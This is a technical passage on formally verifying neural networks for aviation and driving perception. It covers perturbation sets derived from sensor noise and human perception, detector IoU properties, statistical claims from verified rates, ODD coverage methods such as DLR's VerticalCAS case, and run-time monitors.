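Engineers can use data sheets, recordings and experts to help estimate how much variation will occur, and experiments on human perception to estimate how much an image can change before its label becomes doubtful. The perturbation set should be at least as large as the variation in the ODD, but no larger than the range in which the label is still correct. If the variation in the ODD exceeds that range, no epsilon meets both conditions, and the engineers have to narrow the ODD or add another sensor.

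Engineers can use recordings to set a limit with a known confidence, but they need many of them. For example, if they set the limit at the largest brightness change in a set of independent recordings, they need 299 recordings to be 95 per cent confident that it covers at least 99 per cent of future changes, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Consecutive frames aren't independent, so this means something like 299 separate trips.

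A limit can also come from the network's own robustness, but such a limit should not serve as a requirement. In the satellite study, Longuet and colleagues stopped at the signal-to-noise ratios below which their classifier was never robust. This is a sensible way to measure a network's sensitivity, but the same method would have set a less demanding limit for a weaker network.

### From a noise level to an epsilon

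Suppose calibration of a hypothetical camera shows that its noise is normally distributed, independent from pixel to pixel, and has a standard deviation σ of 2 grey levels out of 255. Engineers commonly cut off at 3σ, here 6 grey levels, which gives ε = 6/255 ≈ 0.024.

That range contains the noise on a single pixel 99.7 per cent of the time. But an image has thousands of pixels, and the noise ball contains the noisy image only if the noise on every pixel is within the limit.

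| Input values | Average number beyond 3σ | Chance that none is beyond 3σ | Limit that contains 99 per cent of noisy images | Resulting ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 (32 by 32, grey) | 2.8 | 6 per cent | 4.42σ | 0.035 |
| 50,176 (224 by 224, grey) | 135 | about 10⁻⁵⁹ | 5.20σ | 0.041 |
| 196,608 (256 by 256, colour) | 531 | about 10⁻²³¹ | 5.45σ | 0.043 |

A three-sigma proof for a full-size image therefore covers practically none of the noisy images the camera will produce. Covering them requires less than twice the epsilon, but the runway results show how much harder verification can become when epsilon doubles.

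The three-sigma noise ball is also too large because it includes images the camera will never produce. Random noise with σ = 2 changes a 1,024-pixel image by about 64 grey levels in total, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. At a corner of the ball, every pixel is wrong by 6 grey levels and the total is 192. Limiting the total to 67 would exclude these corners and still include the noise in 99 per cent of images. CROWN can calculate bounds for such a limit, but the limit alone would allow the whole change to fall on a few pixels.

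Processing between the sensor and the network also changes the noise in the input. If a program shrinks a crop from 224 by 224 pixels to 32 by 32 by averaging blocks of 49 pixels, independent noise falls by a factor of √49 = 7, and the 99 per cent limit becomes ε = 0.005. The smallest noise level in the study of the Airbus taxiway classifier, whose crops shrank by the same factor, was 0.05. If that system used a camera like the invented one and averaged pixels this way, we could learn little about the effect of real sensor noise from the study's low verified rate for noise.

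Cohen and colleagues describe their perturbations as plausible, but they don't derive the noise range from a sensor. The upper end of that range, 0.002, is half a grey level, about the error a camera makes when it rounds brightness to a whole number.

### The range that people tolerate

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) argue in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that a change that doesn't affect a person's decision shouldn't affect the network's either.

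They expressed the limit as a visual change, Δv = 1 − VIF, where VIF (visual information fidelity) is an existing measure of how much of the original picture's visible information remains. Δv is 0 if people can't see the change or if it improves the picture, and it approaches 1 as the information disappears. They couldn't use a fixed brightness shift as the limit, because brightening makes a dark picture clearer and a bright one harder to read.

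About 2,000 people, recruited online, saw each picture for 0.2 seconds and decided whether it contained a car. The experiment covered eight kinds of change, with 1,000 altered pictures for each and five people per picture. The tolerated range ends where human accuracy falls significantly below its level on the original pictures. That point was Δv = 0.48 for random colour changes, 0.84 for frost, 0.91 for Gaussian noise and 0.98 for defocus blur. A second limit marks where people start to give a different answer from the one they gave for the original, regardless of correctness. For changes in contrast, this second limit was 0.28, while the accuracy limit was 0.77.

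Hu and colleagues then tested 13 image classifiers on random samples from these ranges. None met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence, but this result is less bad than it sounds. Under Gaussian noise, the accuracy of one widely used network, ResNet50, fell by 0.45 percentage points, and the standard deviation of that estimate was 0.61 points. The requirement also allows no drop in accuracy, so a network that was exactly as accurate on altered pictures as on the originals would pass at this confidence level only about one time in twenty.

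The tests measure average accuracy, but a verifier checks a set of inputs. For a change controlled by one number, such as brightness, engineers could calculate the range of b that keeps Δv below the human limit for each recorded image, then verify that range. This doesn't work for noise, because the participants saw random noise and their results don't show how they would respond to the worst pattern in a noise ball.

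*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 7,718 participants, 14 kinds of change, 16 categories of object and 21 networks. None of the networks, which all date from 2024 or earlier, matched human accuracy over the full range of visual change, and the gap was widest for blur. Newer networks may do better. Under very strong Gaussian noise, with Δv above 0.85, the best three networks were more accurate than people, so human perception doesn't set an upper limit on what a network can recognise.

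The participants coped about equally well with four kinds of noise, so one experiment could set the limit for all four. But networks reacted differently to Gaussian and uniform noise, so each kind still needs its own verification.

Human limits suit some systems better than others. A pilot looks at a runway for longer than 0.2 seconds and can probably tolerate a larger perturbation. Ordinary eyesight provides no baseline for an infrared or radar system. A person may also recognise a car through frost far thicker than the ODD permits, but the network need not work in those conditions.

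### When the right answer changes inside the set

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a noise ball of radius 0.5 around any image contains the same uniformly grey picture. A network can give that picture only one label, so it cannot give the correct label throughout the balls around images of different classes. Engineers can check their own data for the same conflict at smaller radii. If two recorded images with different labels differ by at most 2ε in every pixel, their noise balls of radius ε overlap, and no network can be proved to give the correct label throughout both.

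The label can also become doubtful without any overlap, as when noise turns a badly written 4 into something like a 9. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, presented at a workshop in October 2025) estimates how often this happens. It calls a counterexample a false positive if an expert would accept the network's new answer for the altered picture.

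The experiment used three networks for handwritten digits and three for small colour photographs, with 1,000 random images of each type and the noise levels of the verifier competition (0.03 and 0.05 for digits, 0.03 for photographs). α,β-CROWN found too many counterexamples for people to judge, so an ensemble of other classifiers replaced the expert. A label counted as acceptable if at least 3 of 9 digit classifiers, or 4 of 13 photograph classifiers, assigned it.

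Afzal and colleagues report false-positive rates of 6.9 per cent for digits and 1.95 per cent for photographs. These figures match only the first network of each type, at a noise level of 0.03. Across all networks and noise levels, the rates calculated from their counts are 5.7 and 3.4 per cent.

They also checked the ensemble's decisions on those first two networks by eye. For the digits, the ensemble had labelled 48 of 695 counterexamples as false positives, but 13 of these were genuine errors. It had also labelled 44 false positives as genuine errors. There were therefore 79 false positives, or 11.4 per cent of the counterexamples (the paper gives 12.86 per cent, which doesn't fit its counts), and the ensemble had found only 35 of them. For the photographs, it had found 8 of 35.

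This makes the ensemble a poor replacement for an expert. Missing a false positive wastes some of an engineer's time, but dismissing a real error hides a defect. The ensemble's members were also trained on the same public data sets as the networks under test, so they may make the same mistakes.

In their last experiment, Afzal and colleagues accepted any label that the ensemble had assigned to the original image. For the first digit network, the false-positive rate fell to 3.2 per cent, but the number of proofs rose only from 294 to 307 out of 993. They conclude that ordinary local robustness can be overly conservative. Relaxing it added few proofs for this network, though, evidently because most images with a doubtful counterexample also had a genuine one.

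### Which changes of label matter

Requiring an unchanged label is crude because it rules out harmless errors as strictly as dangerous ones. Suppose the system around the Airbus taxiway classifier stops for any object. Mistaking a vehicle for an aircraft then has no effect, whereas labelling a person "negative" (no object) could be fatal.

To merge harmless classes, let H be the group of labels that lead to the right action. The property becomes

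max of f_i over all i in H > max of f_j over all j outside H.

A failure is an input for which some class outside H scores at least as high as every class in H. For each class outside H, this condition is a short list of linear inequalities, which existing verifiers accept. Longuet and colleagues merged the urgency levels of an anomaly in much the same way.

Requiring only that "person" remain the top-scoring class can be too lax. This requirement holds even if "person" leads by a tiny margin, but a later stage of the system may discard every detection below 80 per cent confidence and so miss the person. The property should then require the confidence for "person" to stay at or above 80 per cent.

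Engineers should also write separate properties for missed detections and false alarms, which can have different limits. They might require the network to keep detecting every person across the ODD's full range of light and haze, but accept false alarms near the ends of that range. They still need the false-alarm property, because a network that always outputs "person" never misses one, and an aircraft that stops unnecessarily may create a hazard behind it.

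*Conformal* methods are an example of the one-sided case. They use statistics to enlarge a detector's predictions until the predictions rarely miss a real object. In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025), a detector labels the moon as a kite, but the guarantee still holds because it covers only missed objects.

### Boxes from object detectors

A detector also draws a box around each object, and a perturbation can move the box off the object without changing the label. The usual measure of box accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for a perfect box and 0 for one that misses entirely. Cohen and colleagues, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, require an IoU of at least 0.5 for every image in the perturbation set.

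Cohen and colleagues first use an ordinary verifier to find the range of each of the box's four coordinates, then compute the lowest IoU over those ranges. Plain interval arithmetic combines the smallest possible intersection with the largest possible areas, although there may be no single box that has both. Their method instead uses the fact that IoU rises as any coordinate moves towards its true value, so the minimum lies at a corner of the ranges. At a noise level of 0.0004, this raised the verified rate from 25 to 97 per cent. Huang and colleagues, in their work on cameras with lidar, use the more pessimistic bound for three-dimensional boxes, dividing the smallest intersection by the largest union.

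The runway proofs tended to fail when the aircraft was far away. For one distant runway, a brightness shift of 0.002 lowered the guaranteed IoU to 0.34. This is a lower bound, so it doesn't prove that the detector fails. The same movement also lowers IoU more for a small box than for a large one, and the runways in these images covered between 70 and 706 pixels. Moving a box two pixels across and two down gives an IoU of 0.40 if the box is 10 by 7 pixels, and 0.74 if it is 32 by 22.

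IoU is also an odd measure of danger because it can allow a much larger shift in one direction than in another. A box 100 pixels wide and 20 high can move 33 pixels sideways and still pass the 0.5 threshold, but it fails after moving 7 pixels up. Whether a landing system can tolerate the first error better than the second depends on how it uses the box. Cohen and colleagues do not specify which threshold the system needs, or from what distance.

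Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection*, build the IoU condition into the network. Most verifiers can't divide one variable by another, so the team rewrites IoU > τ, where τ is now the IoU threshold, as

A_I − τ·A_U > 0,

where A_I is the area of the intersection and A_U that of the union. Extra layers after the detector compute the left-hand side. The areas are still products of a width and a height, so the verifier must be able to bound a multiplication.

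This study also defines three failures separately: missing an object, giving it the wrong class, and detecting one that isn't there. With one object and one predicted box, the first and last coincide, since a box that misses the object also detects an object that isn't there. The study's runway detector had an average IoU of only 0.52 before any perturbation, so a small drop would take the average below a threshold of 0.5.

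Real detectors propose many boxes and then run non-maximum suppression, which discards boxes that overlap a higher-scoring one. The object detector in the verifier competition avoids this step. As Kaulen and colleagues describe it, the property concerns the raw outputs and holds if at least one box still predicts the same object with enough confidence, however many false boxes appear alongside it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, include non-maximum suppression and check whether an object can disappear. They verify the suppression step formally, but the overall result is probabilistic because they estimate the range of the network's outputs from a distribution of perturbations.

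*IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026) extends IoU verification to detectors that adjust a set of predefined boxes, but again only for a single object. *LipSSD* (July 2026) still described formal verification of detectors as limited in scope and not yet applicable to large models and data sets.

### From a hazard to a tolerance

The tolerance should come from a hazard at the level of the whole system. For a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the taxiway centre line, the derivation might look like this, with invented figures:

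1. A wheel leaves the tarmac when the aircraft is 4 metres off the centre line.
2. Wind, steering and delays can account for 2.5 metres, which leaves 1.5 metres for the network.
3. At the recorded data point, the network's estimate is already wrong by 0.6 metres.
4. The output tolerance τ is the remaining 0.9 metres.

The third step, which is easy to forget, gives each data point its own tolerance. If the network is wrong by more than 1.5 metres at the recorded point, no tolerance is left and the image counts as an error. The steering tolerance in the CARLA study similarly came from the lane width, while specialists used their judgement to set the bow-tie limits for the Airbus stress predictor.

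A tolerance does not have to be symmetrical. For a system that brakes for obstacles, overestimating a distance is more dangerous than underestimating it, so the permitted interval might run from 5 metres below the recorded estimate to 1 metre above. The alarm threshold that Refaeli and colleagues used for wildfires limits the output in only one direction.

Deriving the error limit before running the verifier also keeps the verifier's weaknesses from influencing it. In *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026), which verifies networks that locate key points on an aeroplane, loose verifier bounds mattered more when the error limits were tighter. Loose bounds can make a proof fail even when the network meets the limit, and an engineer under pressure would be tempted to relax the limit until the proofs succeeded.

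When one network feeds another, both must tolerate the same disturbance. Cohen and colleagues compare their runway detector with another team's later-stage network, which finds the runway's exact position. All the detector's boxes were stable at a noise level of 0.0002, but the later network reached 100 per cent stability only at 0.00000001. They use the smaller value for the pair. Even that value may be too large, because noise can also shift the detector's box and give the second network a different crop.

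Some hazards take several frames to develop. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped one. The software stops tracking the stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. A single miss is harmless here, so a property that forbids every miss is too strict. But a verified rate of 95 per cent may not be enough, because the failures could all occur in one stretch of fog.

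A property that fits this hazard would require at least one detection in any nine consecutive frames. If one number s controls the fog in all nine, engineers could give the verifier nine copies of the network that share s, each with its own recorded frame. A counterexample would then be one fog density at which the detector misses the car in all nine frames.

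## From verified data points to a claim about the whole domain

A verified rate of 98 per cent applies only to the data points that were checked. The next image from the camera will usually lie outside every verified perturbation set, so a claim about the whole operational design domain needs either statistics or some way of extending the proofs.

### How much of the domain the proofs cover

A grey-scale image of 32 by 32 pixels is one point in a cube with 1,024 dimensions, each running from 0 to 1. A noise ball of radius 0.05 spans 0.1 in each dimension, so it fills at most 0.1^1024 = 10^−1024 of the cube. A million such balls fill at most 10^−1018 of it. A range of brightness shifts has no volume because it is a line through the cube.

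Verified sets will therefore never cover the whole pixel cube. This gap matters less than its size suggests, because nearly all of the cube consists of random patterns that no taxiway camera will record. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) report in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* that verification over the whole cube always produces counterexamples that experts reject, such as images without any texture. The useful figure would be the share of real images that the proofs cover, but nobody has a formula for the set of real images.

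Counting combinations of ODD parameter bands gives a coarser measure. In the example of eight parameters with five bands each, suppose 50 well-chosen recordings cover all 700 pairwise combinations, as EASA expects for performance. They occupy at most 50 of the 390,625 cells, or 0.013 per cent. They also miss most three-parameter combinations. There are 7,000 of these (56 ways to choose three parameters, with 125 combinations of bands for each), and each recording covers 56, so 50 recordings cover at most 2,800. A data set with perfect pairwise coverage may therefore contain no image that combines a low sun, damp tarmac and poor visibility, and a network that fails only under that combination could pass.

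### The verified rate as a sample

Pollsters learn about millions of voters from a thousand interviews, and engineers can use data points in the same way. Let q be the share of inputs in real use for which the verifier would not prove local robustness, whether because of a counterexample or a timeout. If engineers draw n data points independently and at random from real use, the chance that all of them verify is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit for q is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

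q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

For 1,000 points that all verify, the limit is 0.3 per cent. If 50 of them fail, it rises to 6.3 per cent. For the Airbus stress predictor trained for 2 epochs, 442 of 1,000 points failed, so the limit is about 47 per cent. A limit of one in a million would require about 3 million points with no failures. At 70 seconds per proof, roughly the time the Airbus taxiway classifier needed for brightness, that would take nearly seven years on one machine.

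If the property requires the true label, every verified point is also correctly classified, so the limit on q also limits the error rate. Ordinary testing gives the same limit, since 1,000 correct answers on 1,000 independent images also put the error rate below 0.3 per cent. Unlike testing, the proofs also show that for at least 99.7 per cent of inputs in real use, no variation in the perturbation set causes a failure, however rare that variation is.

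Verifying robustness around every recorded image isn't always the right target, because some images may lie next to a border between classes. In the NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) ask for robustness everywhere except at such borders.

### Correlation, selection and drift

The 3/n rule assumes independent points. Suppose the 1,000 frames come from 20 taxi trips with 50 frames each, and the correlation between results within a trip is 0.9. The usual correction for clusters treats the frames as equivalent to about 22 independent ones, which raises the upper limit from 0.3 to about 13 per cent. Even a correlation of 0.05 raises the limit to 1 per cent.

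Engineers can't estimate this correlation from 1,000 successes, because the results don't vary, so they have to assume a value. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. Salako derives conservative limits that allow for dependence between tests. Taking one frame per trip is simpler, but 1,000 points then require 1,000 trips.

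Selecting the data points also changes what the rate means. Elboher and colleagues tried to verify only the 1,145 taxiway images that the Airbus classifier got right. For contrast changes of up to 0.1, they proved 1,103 of these robust, which is 96 per cent of the selected images but 82 per cent of all 1,342 test images. Leaving out the errors is reasonable in a study of robustness, but the classifier will also make errors in operation. A claim about the whole domain should therefore use the lower figure, which equals the verified rate multiplied by the accuracy.

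Drift is harder to correct because it happens after the analysis. Agogino and colleagues note that the test data stand in for an unknown distribution of inputs in real use, which can shift with the time of day or the weather. Suppose proofs fail for 0.1 per cent of images in clear air and 10 per cent in haze. If 2 per cent of images are taken in haze, proofs fail for 0.3 per cent of all images. With the same network and the same proofs, a winter with 20 per cent haze raises that figure to 2.1 per cent.

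### Reliability weighted by use

In the haze example, an engineer who had kept the two results separate could update the total by changing the weights. Software engineers call these weights an operational profile, which gives the probability of each kind of input in real use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) notes that autonomous vehicles likewise need probabilities for the scenarios within the operational design domain, not just a list of possible scenarios.

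Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, combine an operational profile with local robustness. They divide the input space into small cells and calculate the probability λ that the network misclassifies the next input:

λ = Σ Opᵢ·λᵢ,

where Opᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the network gets wrong. The method has five steps:

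1. Find the smallest distance between data points with different labels, and make the cells smaller than that, so that each cell should have only one correct label.
2. Estimate Opᵢ from how densely the recorded data lie around the cell.
3. Label the cell. If it contains data, use their label. If it is empty, use the label that the network itself gives most often there. If it contains data with different labels, count the whole cell as wrong.
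4. Test random inputs from the cell to estimate λᵢ.
5. Add up the products, and calculate a confidence limit from the uncertainty in both estimates.

Zhao and colleagues tried this on points in a square, which could represent red and green traffic lights, and on two collections of small images.

| Data | Error on test set | Average over cells, unweighted | Estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
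| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

On the square, the weighted estimate is higher than the plain average because the inputs are densest near the border between the classes, where most errors occur. But the estimate is still less than a third of the error on the test set, and its upper confidence limit is only slightly higher. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low cell average to the network's robustness. Step 3 may also contribute, because it takes an empty cell's label from the network, so a network that is wrong throughout the cell is counted as right. Zhao and colleagues call trusting the network's label a strong assumption where the network has regions of very poor performance, and the confidence limit doesn't allow for the assumption being wrong.

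The square has 62,500 cells, but that number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For images, the team compressed each picture into 8 or 16 numbers, divided that smaller space into cells, and examined only the most probable ones, 170,000 for digits and 23,000 for photographs. Examining them one after another would take about 20 hours for the digits and 43 hours for the photographs. The image results have no confidence limits.

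A verifier could replace the random tests in step 4. Engineers would set λᵢ to 0 for every cell that the verifier proves and to 1 for every other cell. If the labels and the profile are correct, λ is then at most the total probability of the unproved cells. An ordinary verified rate is a crude version of the same calculation. Zhao and colleagues call averaging local results over the test set naive, because it assumes that the test set matches real use and sets the perturbation size less rigorously.

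Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extend the model. They draw noise balls at random from those around the recorded images, rather than taking the most probable cells, and weight each result by the estimated profile. This gives a confidence limit for images too, but the calculation omits regions without recordings. They also estimate the weights from the same data set that supplies the balls. If that data set already contains each condition as often as it occurs in use, the weighting counts common conditions twice.

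They also dispute the need for proof. A verifier rejects a noise ball if even one input in a billion fails, whereas their model measures the proportion of failing inputs, which they consider more useful in practice. That is reasonable for random sensor noise, but less so for deliberate attacks or for a brightness level that makes the network fail every time it occurs.

### Unseen images fall outside the verified sets

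In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) sharply criticise proofs around data points. They measured the distance between every pair of MNIST images that show the same digit, as the largest difference in any one pixel. For each digit, even the closest pair was much further apart than 0.05, the largest noise level for MNIST networks in the 2021 verifier competition. A verified ball of that radius around one image therefore contained no other image of the same digit. They conclude that the neighbourhoods of the training images would cover 0 per cent of the test images even if every neighbourhood were verified.

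This measure of distance is severe because a large change in a single pixel is enough to separate two images, and sharp edges produce such changes. Taxiway images have sharp edges, as handwritten digits do. If a line with a brightness of 0.8 on tarmac of 0.2 moves by one pixel, the pixels at its edge change by 0.6, which is twelve times the radius of the ball.

The criticism shows that the verified rate cannot be read as the share of the domain covered. It does not undermine the statistical argument, because that argument does not require the next image to lie inside a verified set.

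Geng and colleagues propose defining the set by which neurons in the network are active. A ReLU is active when its output is positive and inactive otherwise. For each digit, they find the neurons that are active in at least 99 per cent of the training images and those that are inactive in at least 99 per cent. Together these form an activation pattern. They then use the verifier Marabou to try to prove that every possible input with this pattern receives the right label, however far it lies from any recorded image. Fixing the state of many neurons also makes the proof easier, because the verifier has fewer ReLUs to split into active and inactive cases.

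For the digit 1, Marabou proved this over the entire input space, and 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1 (84 per cent) follow the pattern. A pattern made only of neurons that are active in every training image of a 1, or inactive in every one, would cover 99 per cent of the test images. But that pattern is too loose, because even within a noise ball of 0.2 the network confused some inputs that followed it with other digits. Requiring neurons to agree in only 95 per cent of the training images adds more neurons to the pattern, and only 40 per cent of the test images then follow it.

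The 84 per cent applies only to the digit 1, which varies less than the others. The patterns for the other nine digits match between 71 and 82 per cent of their test images. Each of these nine patterns also matches at least one test image with a different label, so if a proof covered the whole pattern, the network would give that image a label other than the recorded one. On colour photographs, Geng and colleagues used patterns only to shrink the noise ball. At ten times the original noise level, they verified three of seven images, each against a single wrong class.

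*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) builds on this by searching for patterns with as few neurons as possible, since each neuron removed lets more inputs match the pattern. *AutoSpec* (2024), a method for generating specifications automatically, scores coverage by counting the data points that no specification covers. It also scores accuracy, because a specification that allowed any output would cover every data point without proving anything about the network.

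The activation-pattern approach seems to have no published rebuttal, but it has an obvious weakness as evidence about an ODD. The trained network determines which images the proof covers. A badly written 1 that the network misclassifies will not follow a verified pattern for 1, so it falls outside the claim instead of counting against it. An engineer also can't tell from a pattern which fog densities or sun elevations it includes.

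### Counting the gaps: DLR's method

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, return to the ODD parameters and try to make complete coverage feasible. Their method, developed at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), has five steps:

1. Group related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, and check that the grouping hides no safety-relevant difference.
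2. Analyse the dependencies. Some follow exactly from physics, while others are statistical and need data.
3. Use the dependencies to remove combinations that are impossible or harmless. Removing merely improbable ones requires the certification authority's agreement.
4. Divide the remaining ranges into bins, with finer bins where a parameter matters more for safety.
5. Count the combinations of bins that contain at least one executed scenario. List the empty ones, generate scenarios for them, and repeat until none is left.

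The case study is VerticalCAS, which advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft.

| Parameter | Range | Bins | Bins after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
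| Previous advisory | nine values | 9 | 1 |

The full grid has 55,296,000 combinations. In the available scenarios the intruder always flies level, so the team reduced its vertical rate to one bin. They did the same for the previous advisory because it doesn't describe the geometry of the encounter. That left 192,000 combinations.

Two physical constraints reduced this further. With τ seconds left, an aircraft that climbs or descends at 3,200 feet per minute (53 feet per second) can close a gap of 53τ feet. A near collision means a separation of less than 100 feet, so only relative altitudes up to

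h_max = min(1,500, 100 + 53τ)

can still lead to one. At τ = 10 seconds this is about 630 feet, and from 26 seconds the whole range matters. The second constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. After both, 76,416 combinations remained.

The team then checked 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations. These rows fell into only 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations, or 2.6 per cent. Low coverage was expected because the earlier simulations had other purposes, but the result shows that a large data set can cover very little of the domain. The method also gives engineers a list of the 74,415 combinations that still need a scenario.

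The second constraint casts doubt on Stefani and colleagues' claim that the reduction discards no safety-relevant combination. If the aircraft is 300 feet below the intruder and descending, with 40 seconds to go, the encounter is harmless as long as the current motion continues, but a network that wrongly advises a climb could turn it into a collision. Because the constraint defines danger by the current motion, it removes exactly such cases from the check. Merging the nine previous advisories into one bin carries a similar risk, because the system's next advisory depends on the previous one.

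The method also leaves out purely categorical parameters, such as the state of the tarmac, unless engineers can put them on a scale. It counts a combination of bins as covered after one scenario, regardless of how the network behaved. Stefani and colleagues note that coverage shows where testing took place, and that correct behaviour needs separate evidence. For VerticalCAS, a verifier could supply that evidence, since each combination of bins is a box of network inputs and the verifier could try to prove correct behaviour across the whole box.

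### Splitting the whole domain

For example, each network in ACAS Xu, a related family of collision avoidance networks, has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. All five are also ODD parameters, so engineers can divide the entire domain into boxes and run the verifier on each, without any recorded data.

MathWorks' *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a worked example for the company's software, divides each input range into 12 parts, giving 12⁵ = 248,832 boxes. In 16 seconds, the software proved that the advisory stays the same throughout 88,334 of them, or 35.5 per cent of the domain. It found no violations and left the rest unproven. The advisory was "clear of conflict" in all the verified boxes, so the example proves nothing about situations in which the network has to advise a turn.

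The boxes are large, about 5,000 feet long and 30 degrees wide in each angle. Halving every side would produce 32 times as many boxes and take around nine minutes at the same speed. Halving the sides again would take four and a half hours. Verification will always fail for a box that contains a border between two advisories, however small the box is, so smaller boxes only confine the unproved region to a thinner layer along the borders.

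Checking each box of a grid separately also misses some pairs of inputs. EASA's stability formula compares any two nearby inputs, including those on either side of an edge between boxes. MathWorks' remedy is 32 overlapping grids, shifted by half a box in every combination of directions, so that any two inputs less than half a box apart share at least one box. But the published code shifts the grids by a whole box, which only repeats boxes from the original grid. As printed, the example therefore doesn't establish the global property, though the error would be easy to correct.

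Other projects go further. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) adds a layer that rounds the inputs to a grid, so the network can receive only a finite number of inputs and engineers can check them all. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) combines bounds on the network's advisories with a calculation of every way an encounter could then develop. This checks for the actual hazard, a collision, rather than for a change in the advisory. It also takes a lot of computation. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) needed 198,764 boxes of starting positions even with both aircraft's initial speeds fixed.

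Collins Aerospace uses the same idea to bound the network's error. Agogino and colleagues write that developers can determine only by experiment how well a model generalises to inputs it has not seen. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) presents an exception for networks with a few well-defined, bounded inputs. The method divides the input space into regions and tries to prove that the error stays below a threshold throughout each one. Where the proof fails, it samples or generates more data and divides the region further. Clavière reports using the method to verify a neural network for an avionics function.

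Such a proof requires knowing something about the correct output between the data points. Suppose the correct output at a data point is 10 and can change by at most 2 per unit of input. Within half a unit of that point, the correct output lies between 9 and 11. If the verifier shows that the network's output there lies between 9.4 and 10.5, the error is at most 1.6. If the error threshold is 1.2, the proof fails and the region needs to be split. For a network that replaces a table of precomputed values, engineers can look up the correct output wherever they need it.

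### Why splitting fails for cameras

A camera network takes pixels as input, rather than ODD parameters. Splitting every pixel's range produces far too many boxes, and most contain no recognisable image, so they have no correct label to prove. Splitting the ranges of the ODD parameters is feasible, but each cell then corresponds to countless images, and a local robustness proof around one image does not cover the rest.

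To extend a proof to the whole cell, engineers need a model that maps conditions to images. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) uses such a model for an aircraft that lands by camera, and divides the aircraft's possible states, rather than the pixels, into boxes. As with the image generators for the taxiing Cessna, the result is only as good as the model of the camera's view. People and vehicles on a taxiway are harder to model than a runway because they lack its simple geometry.

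### Checking in operation whether a proof applies

If engineers can't verify the network over the whole domain in advance, they can check each input as it arrives with a run-time monitor, a program that watches the network in use and warns when something looks unfamiliar. The satellite study's conditions on histograms could serve as such a monitor.

For images, the simplest monitor would check whether a new image lies inside a verified noise ball. Given the distances Geng and colleagues measured, this monitor would warn on nearly every frame. Most proposals therefore compare features, the values the network computes in its later layers.

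Cheng, Huang and colleagues tried this on an Audi network that takes images of the road and outputs the next point to steer towards. They recorded the lowest and highest value of each neuron in a late layer over the training images, and often the lowest and highest difference between neighbouring neurons. The verifier then analysed only the layers after that one, for all values within the recorded limits. In operation, a monitor warns if any value leaves those limits, because the proof then no longer applies.

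With this method they proved that when the road bends to the right, the network never suggests steering far to the left, but they could not prove that it never suggests going straight on. A second trained network had to identify the right-hand bends, so the proof covers only the images that it classifies as such. The training data came from one stretch of German motorway.

Cheng (2019), in *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving*, trains a network to keep its output within a tolerance Δ of the label even if each feature changes by up to κ. If training fully succeeds, any new image whose features all lie within κ of a training image's features is guaranteed an output within Δ of that training image's label. A monitor could search for such a training image and report when none exists.

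This is probably the closest that verified data points come to covering new camera images, but the guarantee concerns the training image's label, which may be wrong for the new image. Suppose fog hides a person so well that the network's features match those of empty tarmac. The monitor finds a close match, and the proof guarantees an output near "no object" even though a person is there.

No single monitor catches everything. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three kinds, which they apply to a runway detector:

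| What the monitor detects | Example on a taxiway | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions outside the ODD | visibility below 1,500 metres | failures in permitted conditions |
| Inputs unlike the training data | a type of vehicle absent from the recordings | errors on familiar inputs |
| Inputs that the network is likely to get wrong | erratic changes of label between frames | errors that look normal |

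Dario and colleagues stress that an unfamiliar input does not imply a wrong answer, since a network may handle a new type of vehicle correctly and fail on an ordinary one. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes a monitor that warns only when an activation pattern did not occur in training. This guarantee does not cover whether the network's answer is right.

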